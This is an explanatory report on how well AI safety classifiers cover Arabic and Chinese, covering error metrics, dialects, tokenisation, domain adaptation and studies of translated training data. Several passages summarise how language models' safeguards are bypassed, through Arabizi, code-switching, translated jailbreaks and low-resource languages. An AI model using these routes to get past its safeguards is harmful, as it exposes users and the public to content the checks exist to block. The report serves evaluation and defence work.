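# Safety classifiers in Arabic and Chinese: coverage gaps and native-speaker review of synthetic data

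## What it means for a safety classifier to cover a language

A *safety classifier* is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm such as violence, hate or self-harm. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems use these classifiers to screen what people ask and what the systems answer. A classifier placed before or after a language model for this purpose is called a *guard model*. Developers trained many existing guard models mostly on text in English and other European languages. Some have put off Arabic and Chinese to a later release, while others already list both as supported. Whether a safety classifier works in Arabic therefore depends on the classifier, the kind of Arabic and the test.

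### From text to decision

Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a typical safety classifier. Given a prompt or a conversation, it generates either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories of harm involved. Its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists fourteen categories, including violent crimes, privacy and elections. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Text is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

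Many classifiers output a number instead, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the value above which the system treats the text as unsafe. In an example from the documentation of an older moderation model, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411*, the customer sets the threshold for sexual content at 0.1, the model gives a message a score of 0.3, and the service blocks the request. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its content filter suggests a lower setting for children's games than for games aimed at adults.

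Developers use data to choose a classifier's default threshold. Mistral AI chose the value that worked best on an internal test set, and warns customers who build rules on the raw scores that they may have to recalibrate as the model changes. *FanarGuard* (2025), a filter for Arabic and English, uses the threshold that gave the best average result on its training sets. A threshold that works well for one mix of languages may work badly for another. A classifier could therefore rank Arabic messages by harmfulness in roughly the right order and still let too many harmful ones through.

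*Prompt screening* classifies the user's message before the language model answers, and *response screening* classifies the answer. According to Meta, prompt screening stops unsafe content early, while response screening gives the language model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely, so the user loses the answer only if it is harmful. In Meta's internal tests, prompt screening reduced violations more than response screening did, but it raised the refusal rate more. Some guard models do only one of the two jobs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes a classifier that screens only prompts. A good result on Arabic prompts is not evidence that a classifier works on Arabic responses.

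### Counting the errors

Evaluators score a classifier by comparing its output with *gold labels*, the judgements of human annotators. Some instead use a language model, called an *LLM judge*, to label the text. This is cheaper but adds its own errors. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, found that general-purpose Arabic language models varied considerably in this role.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 Arabic messages, and the annotators judged 100 of them harmful. The counts in this table are invented.

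| | Classifier flags as unsafe | Classifier passes as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as safe, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags as unsafe, 45 of 900, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it catches, 80%, and always equals 100% minus the false-negative rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

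F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It also depends on how much of the test is harmful text. If the test in the example had 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, with the same two error rates, precision would rise to 94% and F1 to 0.86. F1 scores from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

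A single F1 score can also hide which kind of error has grown. On Meta's own test of response screening, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 61% in English and an average of 51% across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Recall falls further, from 69% in English to 43% in the other seven languages, so the classifier passes 57% of the harmful responses there. Its false-positive rate is also lower in those languages, at 3% compared with 11% in English. The classifier therefore flags a smaller share of both harmful and harmless responses outside English, as it would if its threshold were raised. Meta's average includes neither Arabic nor Chinese.

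Changing a classifier's setting can move F1 just as far within one language. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, an English test, the largest version scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode; on Aegis, also English, it scores 91.4 and 76.0. The Qwen team's published average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test, so a company that has to choose one mode in advance should expect a lower average.

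### What an average hides

An average across languages can hide a high miss rate in one of them. Suppose a classifier has a false-negative rate of 5% in nine languages and 40% in a tenth. The average is (9 × 5 + 40) / 10 = 8.5%, which may look tolerable, even though the classifier misses two in five harmful messages in the tenth language. If that language accounts for 2% of all harmful messages, weighting by traffic hides the problem further by lowering the overall rate to 5.7%.

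A claim about a safety classifier's performance in Arabic means little without the name of the test. *CultureGuard* (2025) gives F1 scores in nine languages for NVIDIA's classifier Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2. On the prompts in the RTP-LX test, the classifier averages 66.45 across the nine languages, with 97.27 in English, 77.46 in Chinese, 74.74 in German and 24.54 in Arabic. On PolyGuardPrompts, a test translated from English, it scores 82.69 on English prompts and 52.17 on Arabic ones. The gap between English and Arabic is therefore 73 points on the first test and 31 on the second.

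Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, recommend that researchers publish the score for the worst language next to the average. They illustrate this with older results for language models rather than classifiers. Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, had an average harmlessness score of 69.32 across ten languages. It scored 94.0 in English, 89.4 in Chinese, 43.4 in Arabic and 18.4 in Bengali.

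The fullest survey of how researchers build and report such tests is Mustafa and Wu's *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (2026, *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*). They reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine features. They warn that aggregate scores conceal differences between languages. In their starkest example, Amazon's filter, AWS Bedrock Guardrails, scored an F1 of 66.50 on Singlish (the English-based creole of Singapore) and 0.06 on Chinese in the same benchmark. Reporting by language was nonetheless the feature on which the safety benchmarks did best, with an average of 1.44. The per-language numbers often exist, but Mustafa and Wu complain that benchmark authors often fail to analyse them. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure false positives.

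### Four meanings of "covers Arabic"

A developer who writes that a classifier covers Arabic may mean any of these things:

- the language model underneath can process Arabic, because its general training text contained some;
- the developer trained the classifier itself on Arabic examples with safety labels;
- somebody tested the classifier on Arabic;
- the documentation lists Arabic as a supported language.

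Developers can claim support for far more languages than they used to train and test a classifier. The developers of DuoGuard, a guard model in Mustafa and Wu's review, claim support for 29 languages, the same number as its base model. English makes up 81.4% of the seed data from which they built the training set, French, Spanish and German supply the rest, and the evaluation covers four languages. Qwen3Guard's developers claim support for 119 languages and dialects, but the table of its training data names only thirteen and groups all others together at under 6%. For most of the 119, the claim must rest largely on what the base model learned before it was trained to classify. Microsoft's product page *Azure AI Content Safety* advertises support for more than 100 languages, while the company's technical documentation names eight in which it trained and tested its text models, including Chinese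 but not Arabic.

Only testing yields an error rate, and even a test in "Arabic" or "Chinese" usually concerns one variety of the language.

### Which Arabic, which Chinese

*Modern Standard Arabic* is the formal written variety used in news, schoolbooks and official documents. In daily life people use regional dialects, such as Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine or Moroccan Arabic, which differ substantially from the standard and from each other in vocabulary and syntax. Many people also type Arabic in Latin letters, which is called *Arabizi*. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models produced harmful content when a request was written in Arabizi, but not when the same request was in standard Arabic script.

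Chinese varies in both script and language, and the two vary separately. Mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Mandarin is the standard spoken language and the basis of standard written Chinese. Cantonese, the everyday language of Hong Kong and much of Guangdong, has its own words and grammar, which its speakers also use in informal writing. A test on Mandarin in simplified characters does not measure the error rate on Cantonese in traditional characters. Some product lists make part of this distinction. Microsoft's *Language support for Content Moderator API*, which covers an older service, has four separate rows for simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and shows more supported features for simplified Chinese than for the other three.

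*Code-switching* means mixing two languages or varieties in one message, such as Moroccan Arabic with French, or Cantonese with English. It can both help attacks succeed and cause filters to block harmless messages. In one of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, mixing languages within a sentence raised the success rate of attacks on language models by 46.7% over attacks in English alone. In the same benchmark, filters that treat statistically unusual text as suspicious blocked 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 scored zero on dialects and code-switching, the weakest of the nine features.

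### Translated tests and an English-heavy literature

Mustafa and Wu call translation from English the dominant way of producing multilingual safety data. But of the 37 benchmarks they count, only two consist entirely of translations, while eight consist of text by native speakers, two are wholly synthetic, and 25 mix sources. Translation dominates chiefly within the mixed benchmarks. Of the 1.91 million training samples for PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, 77% are machine-translated. Translation can also change the content. SafetyBench, a test in English and Chinese, switched to another translation service after ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered some unsafe answers.

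Matching scores on two translated tests are weaker evidence that a classifier covers a language than they seem. The smallest HaloGuard model scores an F1 of 86.1 both on PolyGuardPrompts, which includes Arabic and Chinese, and on its developers' own multilingual test. The developers find the match reassuring, but both tests were translated from English, so neither can show whether the model detects kinds of harm that the English prompts never contained.

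The review is weak in places that matter most for Arabic and Chinese. One author scored the benchmarks, and the second rescored twelve of them blind. Their agreement was moderate overall (a weighted kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only 0.21 on native data and on dialects. They then sharpened the definitions and revised scores, but no second person scored all 37 benchmarks. The corpus also leans towards English-language venues, so it may miss work published in Arabic or Chinese.

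Safety research also concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 publications from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024, and discarded 28% as unrelated. For 2024, they counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 on everything else, including multilingual work. Mandarin was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as much work as English. Arabic and Chinese appeared mostly in papers that covered many languages, which leaves little room for the particulars of either. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. The count excludes machine-learning conferences and anything published after 2024.

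The main gap in that literature is between English and all other languages, including European ones. Mandarin ranks second, so Chinese has more safety research than French, German or Spanish. Some recent classifiers cover both Arabic and Chinese. The French company Mistral AI trained its moderation model on both, and NVIDIA lists Arabic and Mandarin among the nine languages that *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* supports. *BabelSafe* (2026) drew on eleven multilingual guard models for its comparison. Chinese makes up 26.64% of Qwen3Guard's training data, the largest share of any language, compared with 21.9% for English. Arabic makes up 4.71%, more than German, French or Spanish.

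## Why a boundary learned in English and European languages transfers poorly

Machine-learning researchers call it *domain adaptation* when a classifier trained on one kind of text has to work on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then used for a new user. Each user receives a different mix of email, but the filter should still work reasonably well if users mostly agree on what spam is. Moving a safety classifier from English to Arabic or Chinese is harder, because the text looks entirely different and people may also disagree about which messages are harmful.

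### A limit on the error in a new language

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in the new domain. For a classifier that learned from English and now screens Arabic, it has this form:

error in Arabic ≤ error in English + ½ × distance + joint error

The *error* is the share of all messages the classifier labels wrongly. The *distance* measures how different English and Arabic messages look to this type of classifier. The *joint error* is the lowest sum of English and Arabic error any single rule can reach. If the English error is 5%, half the distance is 10% and the joint error is 4%, the Arabic error is at most their sum, 19%. The full theorem adds a margin for estimating the distance from a limited sample.

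Any two rules that the classifier could have learned disagree on some share of English messages and some share of Arabic ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two shares, across all pairs of rules. For raw text, the distance is as large as it can be, because one rule might flag everything in Arabic letters while another flags nothing. These rules never disagree on English messages and always disagree on Arabic ones, so half the distance is 100%, and the limit does not rule out the classifier being wrong about every Arabic message.

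The limit is more informative for multilingual models, which convert text into lists of numbers (*embeddings*) before classifying it. If the embedding of an Arabic threat is close to that of the same threat in English, a boundary between safe and unsafe text learned in English can also work in Arabic. Developers can estimate how far apart the languages are without safety labels by training a second classifier to tell English embeddings from Arabic ones. The more mistakes it makes, the closer the two languages' embeddings are.

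The formula gives only a maximum error, so a large distance does not prove that a classifier will fail. It also counts missed harm and false alarms together. In the previous section's invented example, the classifier mislabelled only 6.5% of 1,000 messages but missed 20% of the harmful ones.

Labelled Arabic examples make the classifier depend less on English. Suppose training weights Arabic errors by α and English errors by 1 − α. The error that training minimises differs from the true Arabic error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × distance + joint error), apart from sampling noise. Setting α to 1 reduces this bound to zero, but the classifier then learns only from the Arabic examples, which may be too few. In experiments on sentiment classification, Ben-David and colleagues got better results with intermediate weights than with either domain alone or with equal weight for every example.

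### Pretraining data, tokens and script

Several of the causes that researchers propose would increase the distance between embeddings of the same sentence in different languages. The most obvious is a lack of pretraining data, the general text from which the underlying language model learned. If little of that text was in Arabic, the model may represent Arabic sentences poorly, and the embedding of a threat in Arabic may not be close to that of the same threat in English.

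*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) reports signs of this among South Asian languages. It compares three versions of a safety classifier built on XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages. The versions were trained on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi, which have large, moderate and small amounts of digital text, respectively. Across 15 languages of the region, the Hindi version had an average F1 of 85.62, the Kannada version 84.84 and the Sindhi version 78.03. The training data was machine-translated from English, and machine translation also tends to be worse in languages with little text, so the Sindhi version's low score may come partly from bad translations.

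*Tokenisation* is another possible cause. Language models read text as tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser built mainly on English tends to split other languages into more pieces. Arabic attaches many small words to the main one, so the single written word وسيكتبونها means "and they will write it". Chinese has no spaces between words, so the tokeniser has to divide the text without them. The word for suicide, 自杀, consists of the characters for "self" and "kill", and if the tokeniser separates them, the classifier has to recover the meaning from the two together.

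According to the model card for *RavenGuard-Gen*, netis-ai's small guard model for 18 languages, inefficient tokenisation uses up a small model's context and capacity before it makes any safety decision. The company gives no token counts to support this. It built its own tokeniser, but it also chose its own pretraining data and safety training, so the model's results do not show how much the tokeniser contributed. On a test of responses in 17 languages, RavenGuard-Gen had an F1 of 83.1, lower than the 85.5 of the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has fewer parameters.

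Long token sequences can also exceed a classifier's maximum input length. Because their classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, Bansal and Mishra removed longer items from their data. They lost between 0 and 3% of the items in a few languages, and more where the tokeniser broke words into many pieces. Truncation alone is unlikely to cause a large gap on short prompts, though it could matter more for long conversations.

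An unfamiliar script may also increase the distance from English. Arabic and Chinese share few tokens with English, unlike languages written in Latin letters. The problem can arise even within Chinese, where the word for suicide is 自殺 in traditional characters and 自杀 in simplified ones. The second characters are encoded differently, so a model that has seen mostly simplified text has to learn separately that the two words mean the same thing. In one training experiment, described in the next section, a classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm.

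Bansal and Mishra report that their classifiers were more stable in Galician and Slovenian, which use Latin letters. Icelandic also uses Latin letters, but they attribute its weaker results to its complex word forms, which the tokeniser splits into many pieces. They did not test either explanation, and their results fit the one based on script only loosely. In the smaller version of their classifier, Marathi, written in the Devanagari script, averaged 83.41, above Galician (82.92), Slovenian (82.18) and Icelandic (78.52). Thai had the lowest average of the eleven languages in that version, 77.74, but scored higher than Icelandic and Afrikaans in the larger version. Training on Hindi, a closely related language in the same script, may have helped Marathi more than Latin letters helped the others.

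Safety classifiers can transfer poorly even between dialects of the same language. A model trained mainly on Modern Standard Arabic may not recognise a threat in everyday Moroccan Arabic, and the section on Arabic reports how classifiers perform on dialects. Multilingual research often doesn't address this problem. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) counted simplified and traditional Chinese as one language in their systematic review of 43 papers, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, and likewise combined other regional varieties, because not all papers state which variety they used.

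### Transfer between related languages

Bansal and Mishra wanted to cover 100 languages with training data in only a few. They translated MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, into all 100, averaged the XLM-R embeddings for each language and grouped the languages into eight clusters. English shared a cluster with German, Dutch and the Scandinavian languages. The Chinese cluster included Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Thai, and the Arabic cluster included Persian, Hebrew, Turkish and Georgian. Persian and Turkish are not related to Arabic by descent, so the clusters reflect more than ancestry. Shared vocabulary, script and region may all play a part.

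Bansal and Mishra trained the final classifier on 13 languages from across the clusters, including Arabic and Chinese, so its results do not measure how well a classifier trained only on European languages would do in either. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing this, they trained classifiers on Hindi, on Chinese and on both, and tested each on six languages from the Indic cluster and six from the Chinese one. The table gives the average F1 over six safety tests.

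| Languages tested | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Chinese | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | 86.26 | 82.68 | 87.61 |
| East and Southeast Asian | 85.07 | 85.83 | 87.36 |

Each classifier beat the other in its own cluster, by 3.6 points among the Indic languages but only 0.8 among the East and Southeast Asian ones. Bansal and Mishra suggest that training on Chinese teaches the model features of individual characters, which help little elsewhere, but they did not test this.

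These averages also overstate how well the classifiers work. Four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On the two tests that include harmless prompts, the advantage of training within the cluster was 0.5 to 1.8 points. In both clusters, the classifier trained on both languages did worse on these two tests than the better single-language classifier. Its higher average comes entirely from the four tests with only harmful prompts, probably because it flags more text of every kind.

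Within a cluster, training a classifier on a related language can work about as well as training it on the target language. The Hindi classifier scored 86.11 on Sindhi, compared with 85.59 for the classifier trained on Sindhi. On Assamese, it scored 83.91, compared with 84.65 for the one trained on Assamese. A developer with data only in English and its European neighbours has no data in a language that close to Arabic or Chinese. But the cluster effect in these experiments is a few points at most, while NVIDIA's classifier in the previous section scored at least 31 points lower in Arabic than in English. Even allowing for the differences between models and tests, the distance between clusters seems to have too small an effect to explain gaps that large.

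### Disagreement about what is harmful

The joint error grows when no single rule can match the labels of both groups of annotators. Instructions for brewing beer at home are harmless in Britain, but they help the reader break the law in Kuwait. If annotators in two countries give opposite labels to 6% of messages, and the classifier represents the two versions of each message identically, any label it assigns to those messages is wrong in one country. The joint error is therefore at least 6%, however much data is added from the first country.

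A classifier that can distinguish languages could in principle apply British rules to English and Kuwaiti rules to Arabic. But Arabic is also spoken in Lebanon, where alcohol is legal, and a message in Modern Standard Arabic may contain no hint of where its author lives. If bringing the embeddings of different languages closer together leaves the classifier unable to distinguish the languages, it also cannot apply different standards to them.

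Bansal and Mishra's results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of questions that are harmful in particular cultures, suggest that cultural differences matter. Every question in the set counts as harmful, so recall can be calculated from F1. Llama Guard 3 caught about 16% of these questions, compared with about 96% of the prompts in HarmBench, a general English safety test. The larger version of Bansal and Mishra's own classifier caught about 40% of the Cultural Kaleidoscope questions and about 77% of the HarmBench prompts. The scores do not show whether the classifiers failed to recognise the harm or applied a policy under which the questions are acceptable.

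Policies also differ within a language. On the 17-language test, RavenGuard-Gen flagged 8.5% of the harmless responses, which netis-ai defends as a deliberate choice. The company gives the example of a detailed explanation of how to synthesise a controlled substance, supposedly for a chemistry class. It argues that this answer would count as harmless under the test's labels, but a strict business customer would want to block it. This is a fair point about labels, but it does not explain the whole result. A larger Qwen3Guard model caught more of the harmful responses in the same test (83.2%, compared with RavenGuard-Gen's 77.1%) and flagged only 4.7% of the harmless ones.

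Researchers do not use a common list of harms. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that papers use anywhere from one broad category to 44, and that they name and define the same category differently. If a classifier scores lower on one group's Arabic test than on another group's Chinese test, the difference may therefore come from how the two groups define harms.

### A study of refusals in ten languages

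Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes statistically in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They measured whether language models refuse harmful requests and did not test safety classifiers. The two can fail on different prompts, so the study offers only indirect evidence about classifiers.

The study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages, including English, Arabic and Chinese. Models ran at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Collecting ten answers to each prompt from each configuration produced 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each one was safe. On a sample of 300, its verdicts matched those of two human evaluators in 93% and 97% of cases. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators relied on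 Google Translate for Arabic and the other languages.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the answers with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are model configurations, the questions are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. Their model has four main variables:

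- *safety robustness* (θ), the general ability of a configuration to respond safely;
- *prompt hardness* (β), the difficulty of responding safely to a prompt in English;
- *language difficulty* (γ), the extra difficulty that a language adds to every prompt;
- the *cross-lingual safety gap* (τ), the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.

In simplified form:

P(safe response) = σ(θ − β − γ − τ)

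The function σ turns any number into a probability. If θ is 2 and the other values are 0, the probability of a safe response is 88%. If τ then rises to 2 for one Chinese prompt, the probability falls to 50% for that prompt and stays at 88% for other Chinese prompts. The full model also adjusts for how each configuration performs in each language, and gives more weight to prompts that better separate safe configurations from unsafe ones.

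The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and kept their τ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts were harder and others easier in the new language. When half of all prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were affected, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, the share was between 2.5% and 27%.

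Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language tested, including low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Configurations of the same model resemble each other, so the count overstates the independent evidence, but the proportion was similar with one configuration per model (6 of 16). Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's differences between languages were small, since only about 3% of its answers were unsafe overall.

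Failure to understand the questions does not seem to explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked its answers in English and three low-resource languages and found incomprehension in only 2.2%. Correcting for it changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. When they repeated the analysis on another set of prompts, XSafety, 22 configurations again did worst in English, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Whether a model is weakest in English thus depends partly on the test. The researchers have no explanation for the pattern. Prompts written in English may work better in English, but Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because XSafety was translated by a different method.

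In Arabic, Chinese and five other languages, between 17% and 27% of prompts were harder than in English even after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. The share was higher in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%).

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations were more common among the most extreme prompts. Native speakers found six in the 50 most extreme prompts they rated, where chance would produce about two. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it. In Bengali, hot-wiring a car had become warming it up. A model that answers the harmless question may appear to have failed a safety test. Of the 945 translations that native speakers rated, 11% had noticeable problems or worse, although MultiJail had presented them as the work of native translators.

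A single prompt can also distort a result about a whole category of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps are most common for physical harms such as theft and weapons. The question about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Without those seven, the average gap for theft among the top 100 falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, lower than for most other categories. Weapons, at 2.7, still rank fairly high.

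Some gaps remained even where the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such cases and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Several referred to American matters such as Social Security numbers, and in five the translated request seemed less threatening or specific, or had a different tone. Zhang and colleagues call these mismatches a plausible factor, not a confirmed one, because the sample is small. Like other tests translated from English, MultiJail also omits harms missing from its English prompts.

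### Missed harm and false alarms

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, but not in Arabic or Chinese. A language model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate, and native speakers labelled the prompts and checked the translations.

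Nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less on the African-language prompts. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by class size. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, random guessing would score about 50%, so these models were hardly better than chance.

The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless prompts. Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 in the previous section show the same tendency to miss harm outside English. A separate threshold for each language could correct either tendency, but only if the classifier still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones.

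The study also provides some evidence on pretraining. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general language model with additional pretraining on African languages, had a weighted F1 of 90.6%, the best of the open models. A smaller version did slightly better in African languages than in English, but its English score was only 41.8%. These models differ from the guard models in other ways, so pretraining may not be the only reason the larger one did well.

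Labelled data in African languages helped even a small classifier. Azime and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on examples in English and African languages, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger, though it still did better in English.

Tests that count every unhelpful answer as safe can give language models credit for poor language skills, since some models fail to help with harmful requests only because their answers are garbled or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found few such cases in Grok, but Azime and colleagues found them often in weaker models. A safety classifier does not benefit in the same way, because it has to give a label even when it handles the language poorly.

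### Measured gaps and untested causes

Krasnodębska and colleagues call the assumption that safety behaviour carries over from English "largely untested", and say that safety mechanisms often get worse or fail outside English. Comparing results across languages can show that a gap exists, but finding its cause requires changing one factor and keeping the rest the same. Bansal and Mishra did this, at least approximately, by changing the training language, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of translation quality directly. The evidence for cultural differences is suggestive but rests on small samples or on tests with no harmless items. None of these studies compares two classifiers that differ only in their tokeniser, so the effect of tokenisation on safety classification remains an assumption.

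Many multilingual tests include Chinese and Arabic. In the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, Chinese was the most common language apart from English, with 22 mentions, and Arabic was among the top ten. The researchers left out papers that focus on a single language because they considered the methods and findings similar to those of the other papers, so their review omits most tests written specifically for Arabic or Chinese.

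## What training experiments show about adding Arabic and Chinese

Translated training data can close most of the measured gap between English and Arabic or Chinese. When NVIDIA added translations in eight languages to the training data of an English safety classifier, the average F1 rose from 50 to 78 in Arabic and from 66 to 80 in Chinese, and stayed at about 85 in English. But the tests are also mostly translated from English, so the scores may overstate how well the classifier handles text that Arabic and Chinese speakers write themselves.

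### Translating an English corpus

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated WildGuardMix, an English collection of chatbot prompts and responses, into 16 languages, including Arabic and Chinese. This gave them 1.47 million training samples, and they added 0.43 million from real conversations between people and chatbots.

The researchers used the translation model TowerInstruct to produce the Chinese text. TowerInstruct does not support Arabic, so they used NLLB for the Arabic text. NLLB covers more languages but generally did worse in the languages that both models support. For the test set, PolyGuardPrompts, they used GPT-4o, which translated each text, listed possible errors and then revised its translation. The test set has about 1,700 samples in each language.

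Each translation kept the label of its English original. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the English text, and where they differed, a third model chose the category with the help of WildGuardMix's existing labels. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly outside English. If a translation error changes whether a text is harmful, the inherited label is wrong. In MultiJail, for example, a question about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it when translated into Chinese. With an inherited label, the harmless Chinese question would still count as harmful.

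People rated only about 25 of the 1,700 PolyGuardPrompts test items in each language, although *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the translations as human-verified. Kumar and colleagues drew 50 items per language, about half from the test set, and paid three annotators to rate each one. The translations averaged 81 out of 100 for quality in Arabic and 79 in Chinese.

The annotators also judged whether each English text and its translation were harmful. Their majority verdicts on the two versions almost always matched, so translation seems to have changed few labels in the sample. Agreement between the two verdicts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.96 for Arabic and 0.91 for Chinese. The annotators agreed much less with each other about which translations were harmful, with alphas of 0.40 for Arabic and 0.42 for Chinese.

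The annotators had to be fluent in the language they rated but did not have to be native speakers. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai together required 60 batches of ratings, and each annotator rated one batch per language. Only 22 of the 191 annotators described their ethnicity as Asian or mixed. Many of these ratings probably came from people who did not grow up with the language, though ethnicity is an imperfect guide to this.

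GPT-4o also graded the candidate translation models on the test prompts. It judged 70% of TowerInstruct's Chinese translations entirely correct and 9% bad. For the longer chatbot responses, it judged 48% entirely correct and 10% bad. The published grades do not include Arabic, and NLLB's results in other languages vary too much to indicate how well it translates Arabic. GPT-4o judged 85% of NLLB's Hindi translations of the prompts entirely correct, but only 37% of its Chinese ones.

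Removing bad translations from the training data did not reliably help. After Kumar and colleagues trained a model to detect them and filtered them out, the classifier based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did worse on most tests, while the one based on Mistral AI's Ministral improved. The researchers suspect that some noise in training helps because the tests also contain low-quality text.

### Adapting the text before translating it

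NVIDIA wanted training data that would suit each culture as well as each language. The pipeline in *CultureGuard* starts from the company's own English safety dataset and has four steps:

1. A language model separates text about a particular region or group from general text. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a request for a joke about Jews is cultural.
2. Another model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrites the cultural text for the target culture, still in English. It changes names, places, food, festivals and similar details. For India, the request might become one for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then vote on whether the new text is safe.
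3. Google Translate translates both kinds of text.
4. Two filters remove doubtful translations. The first translates the text back into English and discards it if an English safety classifier no longer gives it the same label. The second uses a language model to grade the translation and discards those with low grades.

NVIDIA also added translated *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The finished dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages. The pipeline needs no human annotators, though people looked at a small subset of the adaptations and found them appropriate. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or changed it only superficially.

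The pipeline keeps an adapted text only if the four models vote to give it the same label as the original. This removes faulty adaptations, but it also removes texts whose correct label changes with the culture. For example, if the models label a harmless question about home brewing as harmful once it is set in Kuwait, the pipeline discards the adapted version. The classifier can therefore learn Kuwaiti names and places from the adapted texts, but not where Kuwaiti standards differ from American ones.

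The adaptation takes place in English, so it also adds no Arabic slang or Chinese wordplay. *CultureGuard* acknowledges this and notes that a fixed list of harms may miss culture-specific ones.

### Scores before and after adding languages

NVIDIA's results come close to a controlled experiment, because the English classifier and its multilingual successors use the same base model and largely the same source data. The table shows average F1 scores from *CultureGuard* across the seven test sets that cover all three languages. The last row shows the Qwen-based version of PolyGuard, since Kumar and colleagues do not publish its scores for individual languages.

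| Training data | English | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 85.4 | 50.2 | 65.8 |
| Translated | 85.3 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Adapted and translated | 85.5 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Adapted and translated, plus jailbreaks and stricter filtering | 85.5 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| PolyGuard | 85.2 | 80.6 | 81.6 |

Plain translation brought most of the improvement, 28 points in Arabic and 14 in Chinese. Cultural adaptation added less than one point in Arabic and about two in Chinese. NVIDIA reports a single score for each test, so differences this small could be due to chance.

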